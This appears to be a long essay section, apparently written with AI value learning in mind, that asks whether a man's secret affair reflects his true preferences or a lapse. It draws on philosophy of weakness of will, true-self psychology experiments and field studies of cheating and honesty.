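Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, generalize the idea that people reveal temptation by limiting their own options. They study choices between menus, the sets of options available later. In their example, a woman prefers in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. If she chooses a vegetarian restaurant over one that also serves hamburgers, she reveals that the hamburger tempts her. Someone who never feels tempted has no reason to avoid the larger menu, because she can ignore whatever she does not want.

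Gul and Pesendorfer give each option x two values. Its commitment value, u(x), is how good it would be if it were the only option. Its temptation value, v(x), is how strongly it pulls at the time. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where each maximum is taken over the options in A. At the time of choice, the person picks whatever has the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference between the temptation value of the most tempting option and that of the option chosen.

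Suppose, using invented numbers, that for Martin an evening at home has a commitment value of 10 and a temptation value of 0, while an evening with his colleague has a commitment value of 4. If the evening with her has a temptation value of 3, he stays at home, because 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 3, but resisting takes 3 off the value of his evening. If its temptation value is 8, he goes to her, because 4 + 8 is more than 10 + 0. Owen's commitment values are reversed, so he prefers the affair even in advance, and its temptation value for him is 8. The table shows what each menu is worth to each man.

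| | Home only | Home or colleague | Colleague only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin, mildly tempted | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Martin, strongly tempted | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Owen | 4 | 10 | 10 |

When Martin and Owen are strongly tempted and have the choice, both spend the evening with their colleagues. In the morning, though, Martin would prefer not to have the choice, while Owen would be annoyed to lose it. Even when Martin is only mildly tempted and stays at home, he would be better off without the option, because resisting it takes effort. Someone who recorded only the evenings he stayed at home would not see that effort or know that he would be better off without the option.

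Analyzing menu choices can account for weakness of will, which revealed preference theory left out, while still relying on what people choose. *Akrasia, instincts and revealed preferences*, a 2011 paper by the economist Alvaro Sandroni, also extends the standard theory to cover one form of this weakness, or akrasia, and describes how to identify it from observable choices alone.

These models leave out some kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that combining two menus cannot produce a menu worse than both, and they admit that this assumption fails if temptations add up. Martin might cope with a late meeting, or with a night when his wife is away, but not with both. *Temptation Driven Preferences*, a later paper, criticises the assumption for ruling out plausible cases like his, but it still treats a desire for commitment as the sign of temptation.

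### Why trust the desire to be faithful?

Even if Martin wants to want fidelity, why should that desire count for more than his desire for his colleague? Watson raises this objection against Frankfurt. Second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so adding them to the conflict creates more competing desires without making any of them more truly the person's own. The person might not care which of his second-order desires wins, and appealing to a third order would raise the same problem.

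Frankfurt had anticipated this objection and replied that the series ends when a person identifies decisively with one of his desires, because he has then decided that there is nothing further to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to go on. He thinks people usually begin by asking what is most worth doing, and then want to act on the answer. On his view, a desire gets its special status from the judgement that something is worth doing, and the second-order volition follows from that judgement.

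Watson's view faces a similar difficulty. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that he gives no reason to think people evaluate themselves correctly, so he has only moved the regress from desires to values. Holton's resolutions have no automatic authority either. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn resolves to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, and then abandons the resolution. Holton thinks this is plausibly weakness of will, yet few readers would say that Huck most deeply wanted to turn Jim in.

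The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that the calmer self should always win. Ostapiuk recounts his example of Captain Ahab, whose crew hold him down and cauterise the stump of his leg while he begs them to stop. Ahab is apparently glad afterwards to be alive. But by then he feels no pain, and Schelling did not think Ahab's gratitude settled whether the operation was worth it. Similarly, on Sunday Martin can easily condemn Tuesday's affair, when he isn't tempted and has nothing to give up.

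The economic models do not settle the matter. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that in Robert Strotz's older approach, where a person's preferences change over time, removing an option is a clear improvement only if it makes each of his successive selves better off. In their own model, his preferences stay the same, so he is clearly better off without the temptation. Yet both models predict exactly the same behaviour when he always gives in, so we could not use Martin's choices to tell which model is right about whether removing the temptation would be good for him.

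The best reply is the weaker claim that the affair is a lapse if Martin accepts fidelity as a standard for himself and this affects how he plans and what he tries to prevent. We don't have to show that his judgement is correct or that it is his true self. Watson adds that people cannot step back from all their values at once, because they need some values to reject others. If Martin disowns the affair from a standpoint he still holds, he has a value he is failing to live up to. A value learner would still need another reason to help him act on it.

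### Cheap avowals

Martin's talks at church are poor evidence that he has any such standpoint, because they are easy to give and earn him respect. But none of these philosophers thinks that professing a value is enough to have it. Watson says that if someone were never inclined to act on an alleged value in suitable circumstances, that would count against his having it. If a man has gone eight months without cancelling an evening, putting off a meeting or trying to end the affair, we have little reason to believe he holds the values he professes in his talks.

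Good conduct can also be weak evidence of what a person values. *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* (2019) discusses Valmont, a character in Laclos's novel *Les Liaisons dangereuses*, who arranges for the virtuous Madame de Tourvel to see him doing good deeds. The deeds are real, but he does them to seduce her. The same paper describes a gambler who sincerely believes that gambling is wrong and feels guilty whenever he gambles, but is unable or unwilling to give it up. The gambler would talk about his principles much as Valmont does.

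We can learn more from what each man does when he has no audience and nothing to gain by pretending. The gambler might leave his bank card at home before walking past the betting shop. Valmont would have no reason to take such a step unless Madame de Tourvel was likely to hear of it. This is why costly disavowal matters. A person disavows his act in this way when he rejects it at his own expense, such as by repaying money unprompted or paying to remove the opportunity. The evidence on regret and commitment bears on how often rule-breakers do this.

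Some evidence also suggests that self-control takes real effort. Holton cites experiments in which people who had to control their emotions, attention or thoughts against their inclinations showed physical signs of effort, such as higher blood pressure and a faster pulse. These results make it harder to believe that all talk of inner struggle is a convenient story, though they do not show whether Martin in particular is struggling.

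### A second phone and eight months of lies

An affair that has lasted eight months and involves a second phone is harder to explain as a lapse than eating one slice of cake, because the affair took months of arranging.

Repetition alone is not a serious difficulty for this view, because a long affair may consist of many short lapses. Holton describes a smoker who wants to give up soon but, each time someone offers him a cigarette, prefers to smoke that one and give up afterwards. He can go on like this for years without ever deciding to remain a smoker. Suppose Martin likewise spends thirty evenings with his colleague, each with the values in the present-bias example. Each evening is worth +2.5 to him when it arrives. But if someone had offered him all thirty before the affair began, they would have been worth 30 × 0.5 × (10 − 15) = −75, and he would have refused.

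The phone is harder to explain because he bought it in advance, but planning to hide something is different from planning to do it. Suppose Martin expects to give in next week whatever he resolves, and a second phone would make discovery less likely, lowering the next day's loss from 15 to 12. A day ahead, the evening would then be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1 instead of −2.5. The phone is therefore worth up to 1.5 to him, even though he would still prefer the evening not to happen. With better concealment, he would start to plan for the evening itself, as Owen does. If the phone lowered the loss to 8, for example, the evening would be worth +1 a day ahead.

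Making the evening impossible would be worth 2.5 to Martin, more than the phone. If he could have asked for a transfer just as easily but bought the phone instead, his choice counts against the lapse reading. Booking a hotel three weeks ahead also counts against it, because the booking creates an opportunity that, on this reading, he wants to avoid. Experiments can show how far cheating is impulsive or planned in general, but the order of events matters more in judging Martin's case.

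Defenders of the lapse reading can still appeal to self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal definition: a person seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite contrary evidence because he has a motive for believing it. Martin may tell himself that every meeting is the last, or that he needs the phone for work. The entry reports that some philosophers think of self-deception as a process that can take a long time. A person may set out to convince himself of something he knows is untrue, and lose his knowledge of the truth along the way. Martin might start telling himself in January that his marriage is over, knowing that it isn't, and believe it by June.

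That would explain how he could plan the affair for months and still accept fidelity as a standard, since he would have persuaded himself that it no longer applied to him. But Martin may instead have stopped caring about fidelity and be deceiving himself when he says he believes in it, as Turner warned. We also can't rely on what he would say in a cool moment if he hasn't had one for eight months. The best evidence would then be what he thought and did before the affair, but he may have changed his mind since.

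## The case that neither the act nor the avowal is the true self

On both readings of Martin's affair, one of his two desires is more truly his than the other. Some writers reject this assumption. They think his desire for his colleague and his desire to be faithful are both his own, and that people who call one of them "real" are mostly saying which one they would prefer he act on.

### One mind described in two ways

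In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, Scott Alexander compares two theories about a man who drinks heavily and says he wants to stop. In what he calls the Naive Theory, the man really wants to stop, but an unconscious force takes control of his actions. In the Cynic's Theory, which is Caplan's view, he really wants to drink, but his conscious mind makes him think otherwise. Like Statman, Alexander thinks deceivers tend to believe their own story, so a cynic should expect the drinker to be sincere. In both theories, the man's conscious mind determines what he says and his unconscious mind what he does. Alexander concludes that the theories differ only in which preference they treat as real and worthy of sympathy.

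The choice between them still has practical consequences. Alexander describes a wealthy liberal who belongs to many environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation, but can't bring herself to give up her SUV and is usually too lazy to sort all her rubbish. A heavy fuel tax would help her live as she wants to if we identify her with her conscious mind, but would get in her way if we identify her with her habits.

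Alexander sides with the conscious mind because he thinks that, unlike the unconscious mind, it is potentially rational, takes account of morality and has experiences. He adds that when the two conflict, the conscious mind usually has the person's own goals, while the unconscious mind has the "goals" of the person's genes or goals that mattered more to our distant ancestors. These may be good reasons to help the drinker stop, but they don't show that his wish to stop is more truly his own. Alexander has just treated that question as a matter of definition.

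His argument also applies to fewer people than it seems to. It works for a drinker who believes what he says. But if Martin stopped believing in fidelity two years ago and hides this to protect his reputation, he consciously prefers the affair and consciously says the opposite. Even a sincere Martin had to think about where to buy and keep a second phone, and an unconscious force can hardly have done that for him.

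### Huckleberry Finn and the whole self

Alexander trusts the conscious mind partly because it takes account of morality, but a person may have learned a bad morality. In Mark Twain's Adventures of Huckleberry Finn, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck grew up among slave owners and thinks that by helping Jim he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but meets two armed men hunting for runaways, who ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck says he is white, and keeps the men away by letting them think there is smallpox on board. He has broken a rule he accepts and lied to hide it, and afterwards he feels that he has done wrong.

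Jonathan Bennett discusses this scene in his 1974 paper *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck has no argument against the principles he grew up with, and only his sympathy for Jim stops him from acting on them. Bennett contrasts him with Heinrich Himmler, who also felt some sympathy that conflicted with his terrible principles, but overcame it. Bennett accepts that people should sometimes act against their feelings, as when a mother hands her sick child to the doctor even though he clings to her and screams. But Huck's case shows that a person's secret conduct can be better than the values he would avow, since helping Huck live up to his would send Jim back to slavery.

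In *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call this inverse akrasia, which means doing the right thing by acting against one's own best judgement. They use it to criticise theories like those of Frankfurt and Watson, which identify a person with the desires or values he endorses on reflection. On such a theory, Huck's kindness to Jim is not part of his true self, so it is hard to see why he deserves credit for it.

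Arpaly and Schroeder propose that how much praise or blame someone deserves for an act depends partly on how well the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated with the rest of his personality. A desire is well integrated if it is deep and doesn't conflict with other deep beliefs and desires, whether or not the person approves of it. Huck's attachment to Jim has grown during their time on the river and affects much of what he does, so it is part of who he is even though he thinks it is making him do wrong.

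In Martin's case, we would look at how each desire fits with the rest of his life. If he has turned down a job abroad for his wife's sake and still looks forward to telling her about his day, his wish to be faithful is deep. If he has also changed his plans, his friends and his opinions since meeting his colleague, his desire for her is deep too. The affair could then express much of who he is, but not all of it.

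Arpaly and Schroeder's theory doesn't settle which desire Martin should satisfy. They meant it to explain praise and blame, and if both desires are deep, each makes the other less well integrated. Someone who rejects the idea of a true self can accept this result, but a friend deciding whether to help Martin end the affair will need another way to choose.

People have disagreed in a similar way about Mark Pierpont, whom The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) describes as an "ex-gay devotee". The Oxford blog Practical Ethics sets out two plausible accounts of his real self. His attraction to men may show it, or it may consist of the commitments that lead him to reject that attraction. The writer Noah Millman, whom The Dish quotes, would bet that from Pierpont's own point of view the real him is "the one in conflict". Millman says the desires and the repression both come from Pierpont, rather than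 from the devil and society respectively.

### What a public self leaves out

Thomas Nagel's 1998 essay *Concealment and Exposure* gives reasons to doubt that what a person keeps back is more genuine than what he shows, an idea that gives the hidden-preference reading some of its appeal. Nagel describes two people who meet at a party after one has published an unfavourable review of the other's book. They talk about property and travel without mentioning the review. Neither is deceiving the other, because both know the conventions of such a conversation. Nobody expects to hear everything another person thinks, so a person's public self can be incomplete without being false.

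Suppose Martin had only felt attracted to his colleague and said nothing. The couples in his class would have had no complaint, since they didn't take his talks on fidelity as a full report of his desires. He could have meant every word and still had feelings he chose not to discuss.

Nagel's defence of reticence doesn't cover Martin's second phone. His wife has not agreed to any convention that lets him have an affair without mentioning it, and he has deliberately given her a false belief about their marriage. Martin's unmentioned desires alone don't show that his public values are false, but we still have to explain why he acts on one of them and lies about it.

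### Whether there is a true preference to find

Špecián (2019), in *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences*, criticises economists who claim to know what people truly want when people's choices suggest otherwise. His main targets are Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommend "nudges", changes in how options are presented that leave every option available. Thaler tells a story about dinner guests who eat half a bowl of cashews in five minutes and are happy when he takes the bowl away. If eating the nuts was a mistake, some preference must count as the correct one.

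Economists have suggested relying on choices that are active, well informed and carefully considered, and on long-run preferences over impulsive ones. Špecián objects that people can be more or less informed, and any cut-off would be arbitrary. If someone opts out of a default, officials could accept that as his preference or try another nudge to bring him back, and they have no clear rule for when to stop. They also can't look for what people would want with complete information and perfect self-control, because no such people exist. Becoming an expert on wine may change a person's tastes, so her choices may not show what a beginner would enjoy.

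Špecián also questions the preference for long-run goals, a criticism that applies directly to the lapse reading. People say they want to live healthy, hard-working and moral lives, but they may say so partly to look good. If officials treat those statements as true preferences, they may push people to live by claims they make partly to impress others. A programme that helped Martin live up to his Thursday class could be doing that.

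Špecián's last objection is a problem for both readings, even if the preceding point might seem to support the hidden-preference one. People may have no coherent preferences underneath their mistakes. Suppose we could question Martin on several days when he was sober, rested and without an audience. If he always ranked fidelity first, we would have found a preference that other influences had obscured. If he ranked fidelity first after seeing his wife and the affair first after seeing his colleague, there might be no underlying ranking to discover.

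Špecián gives good reasons to distrust a general test for true preferences, especially one that governments would apply to millions of people. But we may still be able to tell what people truly prefer in a particular case. If none of Thaler's guests fetches the cashews from the kitchen, that is some evidence that they are glad the cashews are gone.

### How observers decide what is real

People readily judge what someone is like deep down. The philosopher Joshua Knobe, quoted in The Dish, thinks these judgements depend partly on which lives the observer considers worth living. On this view, people who disagreed about whether a gay life is a good one would also disagree about Pierpont's true self.

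Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this idea in three studies. In the first, 130 participants read about people who had changed for the better (such as a deadbeat father who reformed), for the worse, or in a morally neutral way (such as someone who switched to a different kind of computer). Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society or other people, or from neither. They were more likely to attribute good changes than bad ones to the true self.

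In the second study, 201 participants read about changes that either liberals or conservatives would tend to welcome. For example, one person went from denying global warming to supporting the environment, and another from promiscuity to monogamy. Liberals saw more of the true self in the liberal changes than conservatives did, and conservatives saw more of it in the conservative ones.

Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans and found the same patterns. They measured effects by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the otherwise unexplained variation in answers that a factor accounts for. The effect of whether a change was good or bad was 0.39 in the original study and 0.20 in the replication. The effect of whether a change matched the participant's politics was 0.04 in the original and 0.35 in the replication.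 Participants were also more likely to attribute a change to the true self if they thought it fit social norms, although the correlations were small.

The third study, which Lee and Feldman didn't repeat, is closest to Martin's case because it concerned an inner conflict. Some participants read about a man who, like Pierpont, had a strong desire to sleep with men but believed on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. Others read about a man who felt a strong distaste for gay people but believed on reflection that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. The researchers asked whether each man's belief was part of his true self (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014, *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*).

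Liberals tended to say that one man's accepting belief was part of his true self and the other man's condemning belief was not, while conservatives tended to say the opposite. If people equated the true self with reflection, they would have counted both beliefs as part of it, and if they equated it with feelings, they would have counted neither.

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe also used a story from earlier research, loosely based on Huck Finn. In one version, a man called Jim believes in favouring his own race, but sometimes gives in to feelings that lead him to promote racial equality. In the other, he believes in equality but sometimes gives in to feelings that lead him to discriminate. Both versions of Jim wish they could get rid of those feelings. The researchers asked 54 students whether Jim valued what his feelings drew him towards, "despite his conscious beliefs". On a scale from 1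 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), the average answer was 4.41 when his feelings led him towards equality and 6.63 when they led him towards discrimination. The two groups gave similar ratings of what Jim believed and felt, so they seem to have agreed about that and still disagreed about his values.

Judgements about weakness of will showed the same pattern. In one story, a professional assassin decides to look for honest work, but the money tempts him and he kills someone the next day. In another, an assassin decides to go on killing, but is swayed by the feeling that it is wrong and looks for honest work. Both men act against what they had decided was best. Sousa and Mauro found that participants tended to call only the first man weak-willed. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe found a similar difference among 139 adults who read about assassins or robbers.

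They explain these results by suggesting that people believe in a true self that is morally good. Faraci and Shoemaker think their experiments may challenge that explanation, and propose that observers give people the benefit of the doubt. Observers would still need some idea of what counts to a person's credit, so their own morality could influence their answers under either explanation.

### Public deeds and private ones

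Observers may also judge conduct differently depending on how they learn about it. In *Inferences About the Authentic Self*, Johnson and colleagues ran three studies with 478 undergraduates on whether people think actions or mental states reveal more about someone's true self, including when they know little about the person. Labellers who see one text message from Martin's second phone would also know little about him.

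Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2023), in *Virtue Discounting*, studied whether people give less credit for good deeds done in public. Across 14 experiments, they told 9,360 participants about women who did generous or impartial things, such as donating blood or dividing food fairly. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the women's generosity or impartiality at an average of 72.06 when they acted in public and 82.30 when they acted in private. The gap was larger for generosity than for impartiality.

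That ten-point gap partly reflects how the experiments were set up. In some of them, the researchers also told participants why the woman acted, usually for her reputation in public and on principle in private. When they said nothing about motives, the gap was 5.6 points. When they gave her the same motive in public as in private, the difference could have been due to chance. People therefore seem to use publicity as a clue to motive when they don't have a better one.

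Labellers who reason this way would give Martin little credit for his classes. They might also think his secret conduct is especially revealing, but Kraft-Todd and colleagues tested only good deeds. In two experiments, they added a neutral description that didn't mention whether anyone was watching. Participants rated women who were generous in private about the same as women in the neutral description, and marked down only those who were generous in public. This gives no reason to think secrecy would make a bad deed seem more sincere.

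People may be less suspicious of their own public virtue than of other people's. In *People Are More Skeptical of Others' Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own*, Law, Wylie and colleagues report four studies with 2,511 participants. In two of them, participants expected their own public good deeds to seem more principled to others than participants generally judged other people's to be. This difference disappeared when the same participants made both judgements side by side.

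### Labels and the people who give them

These experiments suggest a problem for anyone who asks people to sort conduct into "true values" and "lapses". Suppose 100 people label Martin's affair, and each assigns to his true self whatever they approve of. If 80 disapprove of affairs, 80 will call it a lapse. In another group of 100 where only 30 disapprove, 30 will call it a lapse, even though Martin's thoughts and actions are the same. Real labellers are less predictable, but a value learner that relied on their labels could still attribute their morality to Martin.

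Martin's own label might not solve the problem. Christy and colleagues (2016) asked 183 students to report on their behaviour for five days, and found that the students felt they knew themselves less well on days when they thought they had behaved worse. A rule-breaker who says "that wasn't me" may be describing this feeling. In a later experiment, people who went through a checklist of immoral acts reported less self-knowledge than those given a list of good acts, but not reliably less than those who answered questions about grocery shopping. The difference may therefore come from good memories raising people's sense of self-knowledge rather than bad memories lowering it.

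If "true self" is partly a moral idea, as Knobe suggests, labellers who use their own morality aren't making a mistake. But their labels would then reflect what they think Martin ought to value as well as what he does value. We could separate the two more easily by asking labellers what he did, such as whether he ever tried to cancel an evening, and by recording their own views about affairs.

### Whether the dispute is only about words

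Alexander says the two theories differ only in what they call real, in which case no evidence could support one over the other. This holds only if the conscious mind determines nothing except what people say, but some of his own examples are of people whose conscious wishes affect what they do. He describes trying to overcome procrastination in private, and he mentions that dieters don't get out the cupcakes as soon as they are alone. How often conscious wishes change what people do, and how much effort that takes, are factual questions.

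Alexander makes a similar assumption when he dismisses Caplan's evidence from stickK. He thinks that whichever part of a man's mind wins when he reaches for a drink will presumably also win when he decides whether to sign a contract against drinking, unless the balance of power between the parts is different then. Present bias gives a reason to expect that it is different, and if so, the man's willingness to sign is evidence after all.

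The table shows what we would expect from three versions of Martin, leaving aside other influences on him.

| Situation | He prefers the affair | He is failing to be faithful | He is divided, with no overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has a chance to meet his colleague with no risk of discovery | He takes it | He sometimes passes it up, especially if he can decide in advance | His choice depends on whom he has just been thinking about |
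| He can pay in secret to make meetings impossible | He refuses | He pays, if he expects to give in | He may pay one day and try to undo it the next |
| His church drops its rule against adultery | He stops defending fidelity | He still defends it and tries to end the affair | He feels less pressure, but the conflict remains |

None of these tests would be decisive on its own. A weak-willed man often gives in when nobody is watching, so we would learn little from one unobserved affair and more from repeated restraint. A man who has deceived himself into believing in fidelity might also restrain himself out of habit when alone, though he would be less likely to keep it up if it required a great sacrifice. The free rider from the earlier example prefers his affair but would keep defending fidelity for other people even after the church changed its rule.

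His feelings after losing one of the women could also help distinguish the three. A Martin who was failing to be faithful might be relieved to lose his colleague. One who preferred the affair might be relieved to lose his wife, since he would no longer have to hide. A divided Martin would feel a serious loss either way, because he would have lost something he wanted for its own sake.

Suppose we learned all this about Martin, and also that he turned down safe opportunities, paid in secret to prevent meetings, and kept trying to stop after his church had changed its position. Someone who thinks monogamy is unnatural could still say that the affair showed the real Martin. But if they now expected him to act just as the lapse reading predicts, their disagreement with its defenders would be about which of his desires deserves support.

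## How people behave when they cannot be caught

If Glaucon was right about the ring, people will stop obeying rules once nobody can catch them. Researchers have tested this by giving people chances to cheat without leaving a trace, and by studying a tax that nobody enforces.

### A die that nobody else sees

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and type in the result. Rolls of one to five paid that many Swiss francs (each then worth about 80 US cents), and a six paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged students to roll again to check the die, so the number left showing could not reveal whether a student had lied.

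Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied. But a fair die produces each payoff about 16.7% of the time, so lying is visible in the group's results. The table shows the percentage of students who reported each payoff.

| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if everyone is honest | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| First time (389 students) | 6.4 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 27.2 | 35.0 |
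| Reports untraceable (137 students) | 6.6 | 8.8 | 10.2 | 17.5 | 24.1 | 32.8 |
| Second time (111 students) | 4.5 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 25.2 | 52.3 |

If nobody lies to get the worst payoff, everyone who reports zero is honest. Honest people roll a six, which pays nothing, one time in six, so the honest share is 6 × 6.4%, or about 39%. At most 22% of students would claim five francs whatever they rolled. Five-franc reports were 18.3 percentage points more common than if everyone had been honest, but a sixth of these liars would have rolled a five anyway, so we multiply 18.3 by 6/5 to include them.

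The 39% figure is too high if some students falsely reported zero. It also includes only students who would stay honest after rolling a six, the worst roll, so it leaves out anyone who would lie after a six but not after a three.

Some students lied without claiming the maximum, since far more than the sixth expected from honest reports said they had earned four francs. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that they wanted to appear honest or not too greedy. If they were worried about the experimenter's opinion, they should have claimed more when he could not find out what they had reported. To test this, the researchers had some students take their winnings from an envelope of coins, seal the rest inside, and drop the envelope into a box. Their claims differed little from those of students whose envelopes the experimenter could trace. So the partial liars may have been protecting their opinion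 of themselves.

Another 34 students chose a payoff without rolling a die, and 29 of them took all five francs. So most people's reluctance to claim the maximum seems to come from having to lie for it, although a few may not have wanted to seem greedy.

The behavior of the students who took part twice is hard to explain as a lapse. Anyone who regretted lying the first time could have been honest the second time, but as a group the students lied more. The share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% to 77%. An estimated 27% were honest the second time, although that estimate depends on only five students who reported zero. Some students may have become more confident that nobody was checking. Others were apparently honest both times. Among the 25 students who reported three francs or less the second time, the first reports almost exactly matched the results of a fair die. From these reports,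 Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that at least 35% were honest both times.

### Combining the experiments

The same result appears outside Zurich. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies with similar designs, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a game that pays one dollar per point on a die, an honest group would claim $3.50 on average, and a group in which everyone claimed the maximum would average $6. A group that gave up three-quarters of the difference would claim about $4.13 on average.

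Abeler and colleagues tested many explanations and concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. The second motive complicates the test of Glaucon's prediction, because someone who reports the highest number may worry about looking like a liar even when nobody can prove it. Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy examined this in *Incentives and cheating* (2017). When participants rolled a die in private, raising the prize from $1 to as much as $50 did not reliably increase lying. In another version, they picked a number in their heads before rolling and then said whether the die had matched it. More people lied in this version, and higher prizes increased lying. Some of the restraint in the die-roll experiments may therefore come from a lingering fear of exposure.

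Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, compared four kinds of experiment, using 44,050 choices from 130 articles. In sender–receiver games, one player can gain by giving another false advice. In matrix tasks, people search grids for pairs of numbers that add up to ten and report how many they found. In the other two, people report the results of private die rolls or coin flips. An estimated 51% of people lied in sender–receiver games, 52% in die-roll tasks, 48% in matrix tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks. The die-roll figure is an upper limit, for the reason given above.

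Liars in matrix tasks usually exaggerated only a little. But three-quarters of these tasks were less private than participants had been told, because the experimenter could match each person's claim to their real score. Fewer people lied in die-roll and matrix tasks that allowed this kind of tracing, so some participants may have suspected that they could be traced. If so, they behaved well because they thought someone might be watching, and we cannot infer from their results what they would do unobserved.

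Gerlach and colleagues also found signs that studies with striking results were more likely to be published, and about 63% of the data came from students. The blog Data Colada raises the more basic objection that even coin-flip studies differ too much to be meaningfully compared or combined. If this is right, we should not treat 30% or 52% as the proportion of liars in the population. We can still conclude that under many different conditions some people cheat and others do not, which contradicts Glaucon's claim that everyone would behave alike.

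### Lost wallets

Gerlach and colleagues found that the share of people who lied was about 15 percentage points lower in field experiments than in the laboratory, after adjusting for the type of task and other features of the studies. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger field experiment, in which research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, the assistant gave the wallet to an employee at a bank, hotel, post office, museum or similar place, said he had found it in the street, and left without giving his name. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and the supposed owner's business cards. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

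Employees emailed the owner to report 51% of the wallets with money and 40% of those without. Becker's model, with nothing added for conscience, predicts instead that people will keep a wallet more often when it contains money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, Cohn and colleagues also tested wallets containing $94.15. The reporting rate in those countries was 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. The researchers collected some of the wallets and found more than 98% of the money still there.

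Fear of punishment does not seem to explain this pattern, because cameras, bystanders and differences in American lost-property laws did not meaningfully affect it. Cohn and colleagues instead propose that people wanted to help the owner and did not want to see themselves as thieves. Employees were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key, which was useful only to the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

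Most people did not expect this result. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to predict the American results. On average, these people guessed that 73% of the empty wallets would be reported, but only 55% of those with $94.15. If labellers make the same mistake about Martin, they may overestimate how much of his good behaviour comes from fear of discovery.

The test was less private than a die roll, because a stranger knew which employee had accepted the wallet. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost wallet found honesty* also points out that the stranger appeared to have acted honestly, which may have prompted employees to follow his example. Employees who ignored a wallet with no money in it were probably not tempted to steal anything. Many may have left it in a drawer because writing to the owner was a nuisance. Failing to do the right thing does not always indicate a hidden desire or a struggle against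 one.

### A tax that nobody enforced

People were much less honest about an unenforced church tax in Bavaria than in the wallet study. Protestants there who earn more than about €8,000 owe a small local tax of €5 to €100 a year. The church sends a letter each May, and members work out what they owe and transfer it by September. The church could legally check these payments against state tax records, which would have revealed every underpayment, but it had never done so. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) made this comparison in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* and ran an experiment with almost 40,000 members.

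J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany* reports that 21% of members paid at least what they owed. Of the 79% who underpaid, 92% paid nothing, so about 73% of all members paid no tax. These results are the closest to what Glaucon would expect. Unlike the partial liars in Zurich, most people who broke the rule did not limit how far they broke it.

Dwenger and colleagues then changed the letters that some members received. A letter saying there would be no audits changed payments only slightly, so mistaken beliefs about the risk don't fully explain why people had been paying. Letters announcing a chance of an audit made previous evaders pay much more, but had little effect on people who had already paid in full. An unusually large number of members paid exactly what they owed. Dwenger and colleagues take this as a sign of a sense of duty, since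 someone who only wanted to support the parish would have no reason to choose that exact amount.

Some of the other 80% may have accepted the rule. Letters that simplified the tax also increased payments among the evaders, which suggests that some had found the form confusing or had put it off. Anyone who did nothing became an evader, whereas in the die-roll experiment a person had to type something whether or not they lied. A member may have intended to pay in May and still not have done it by the October reminder. The study also did not ask members whether they defended the tax in public, so we cannot tell how many were hypocrites.

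### Avoiding a fact and bending a coin

People can also break a standard by avoiding information that would oblige them to follow it. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang demonstrated this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). Participants chose between getting $6 while a stranger got $1, and both getting $5. Of the 19 who saw all the amounts, 14 chose the equal division.

Other choosers knew they would get $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but not how much the stranger would get. There was an even chance that the $6 option was also better for the stranger. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but 14 of 32 did not. In the 16 cases where the two people's interests conflicted, only six choosers picked the equal division, compared with about three-quarters of those who had known the stranger's payoffs from the start.

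Many of the choosers seem to have wanted to avoid being knowingly unfair, which is a weaker standard than fairness. If they had wanted above all for the stranger to be treated fairly, they would have clicked, and if they had cared only about money, most of those who knew the amounts would have taken the extra dollar. The groups were small, and some people may have chosen not to click because they didn't care either way. Still, the result suggests a third possibility about Martin. He may sincerely object to hurting his wife and therefore avoid noticing whether she is unhappy, which would make him less likely to feel a conflict he needs to resolve.

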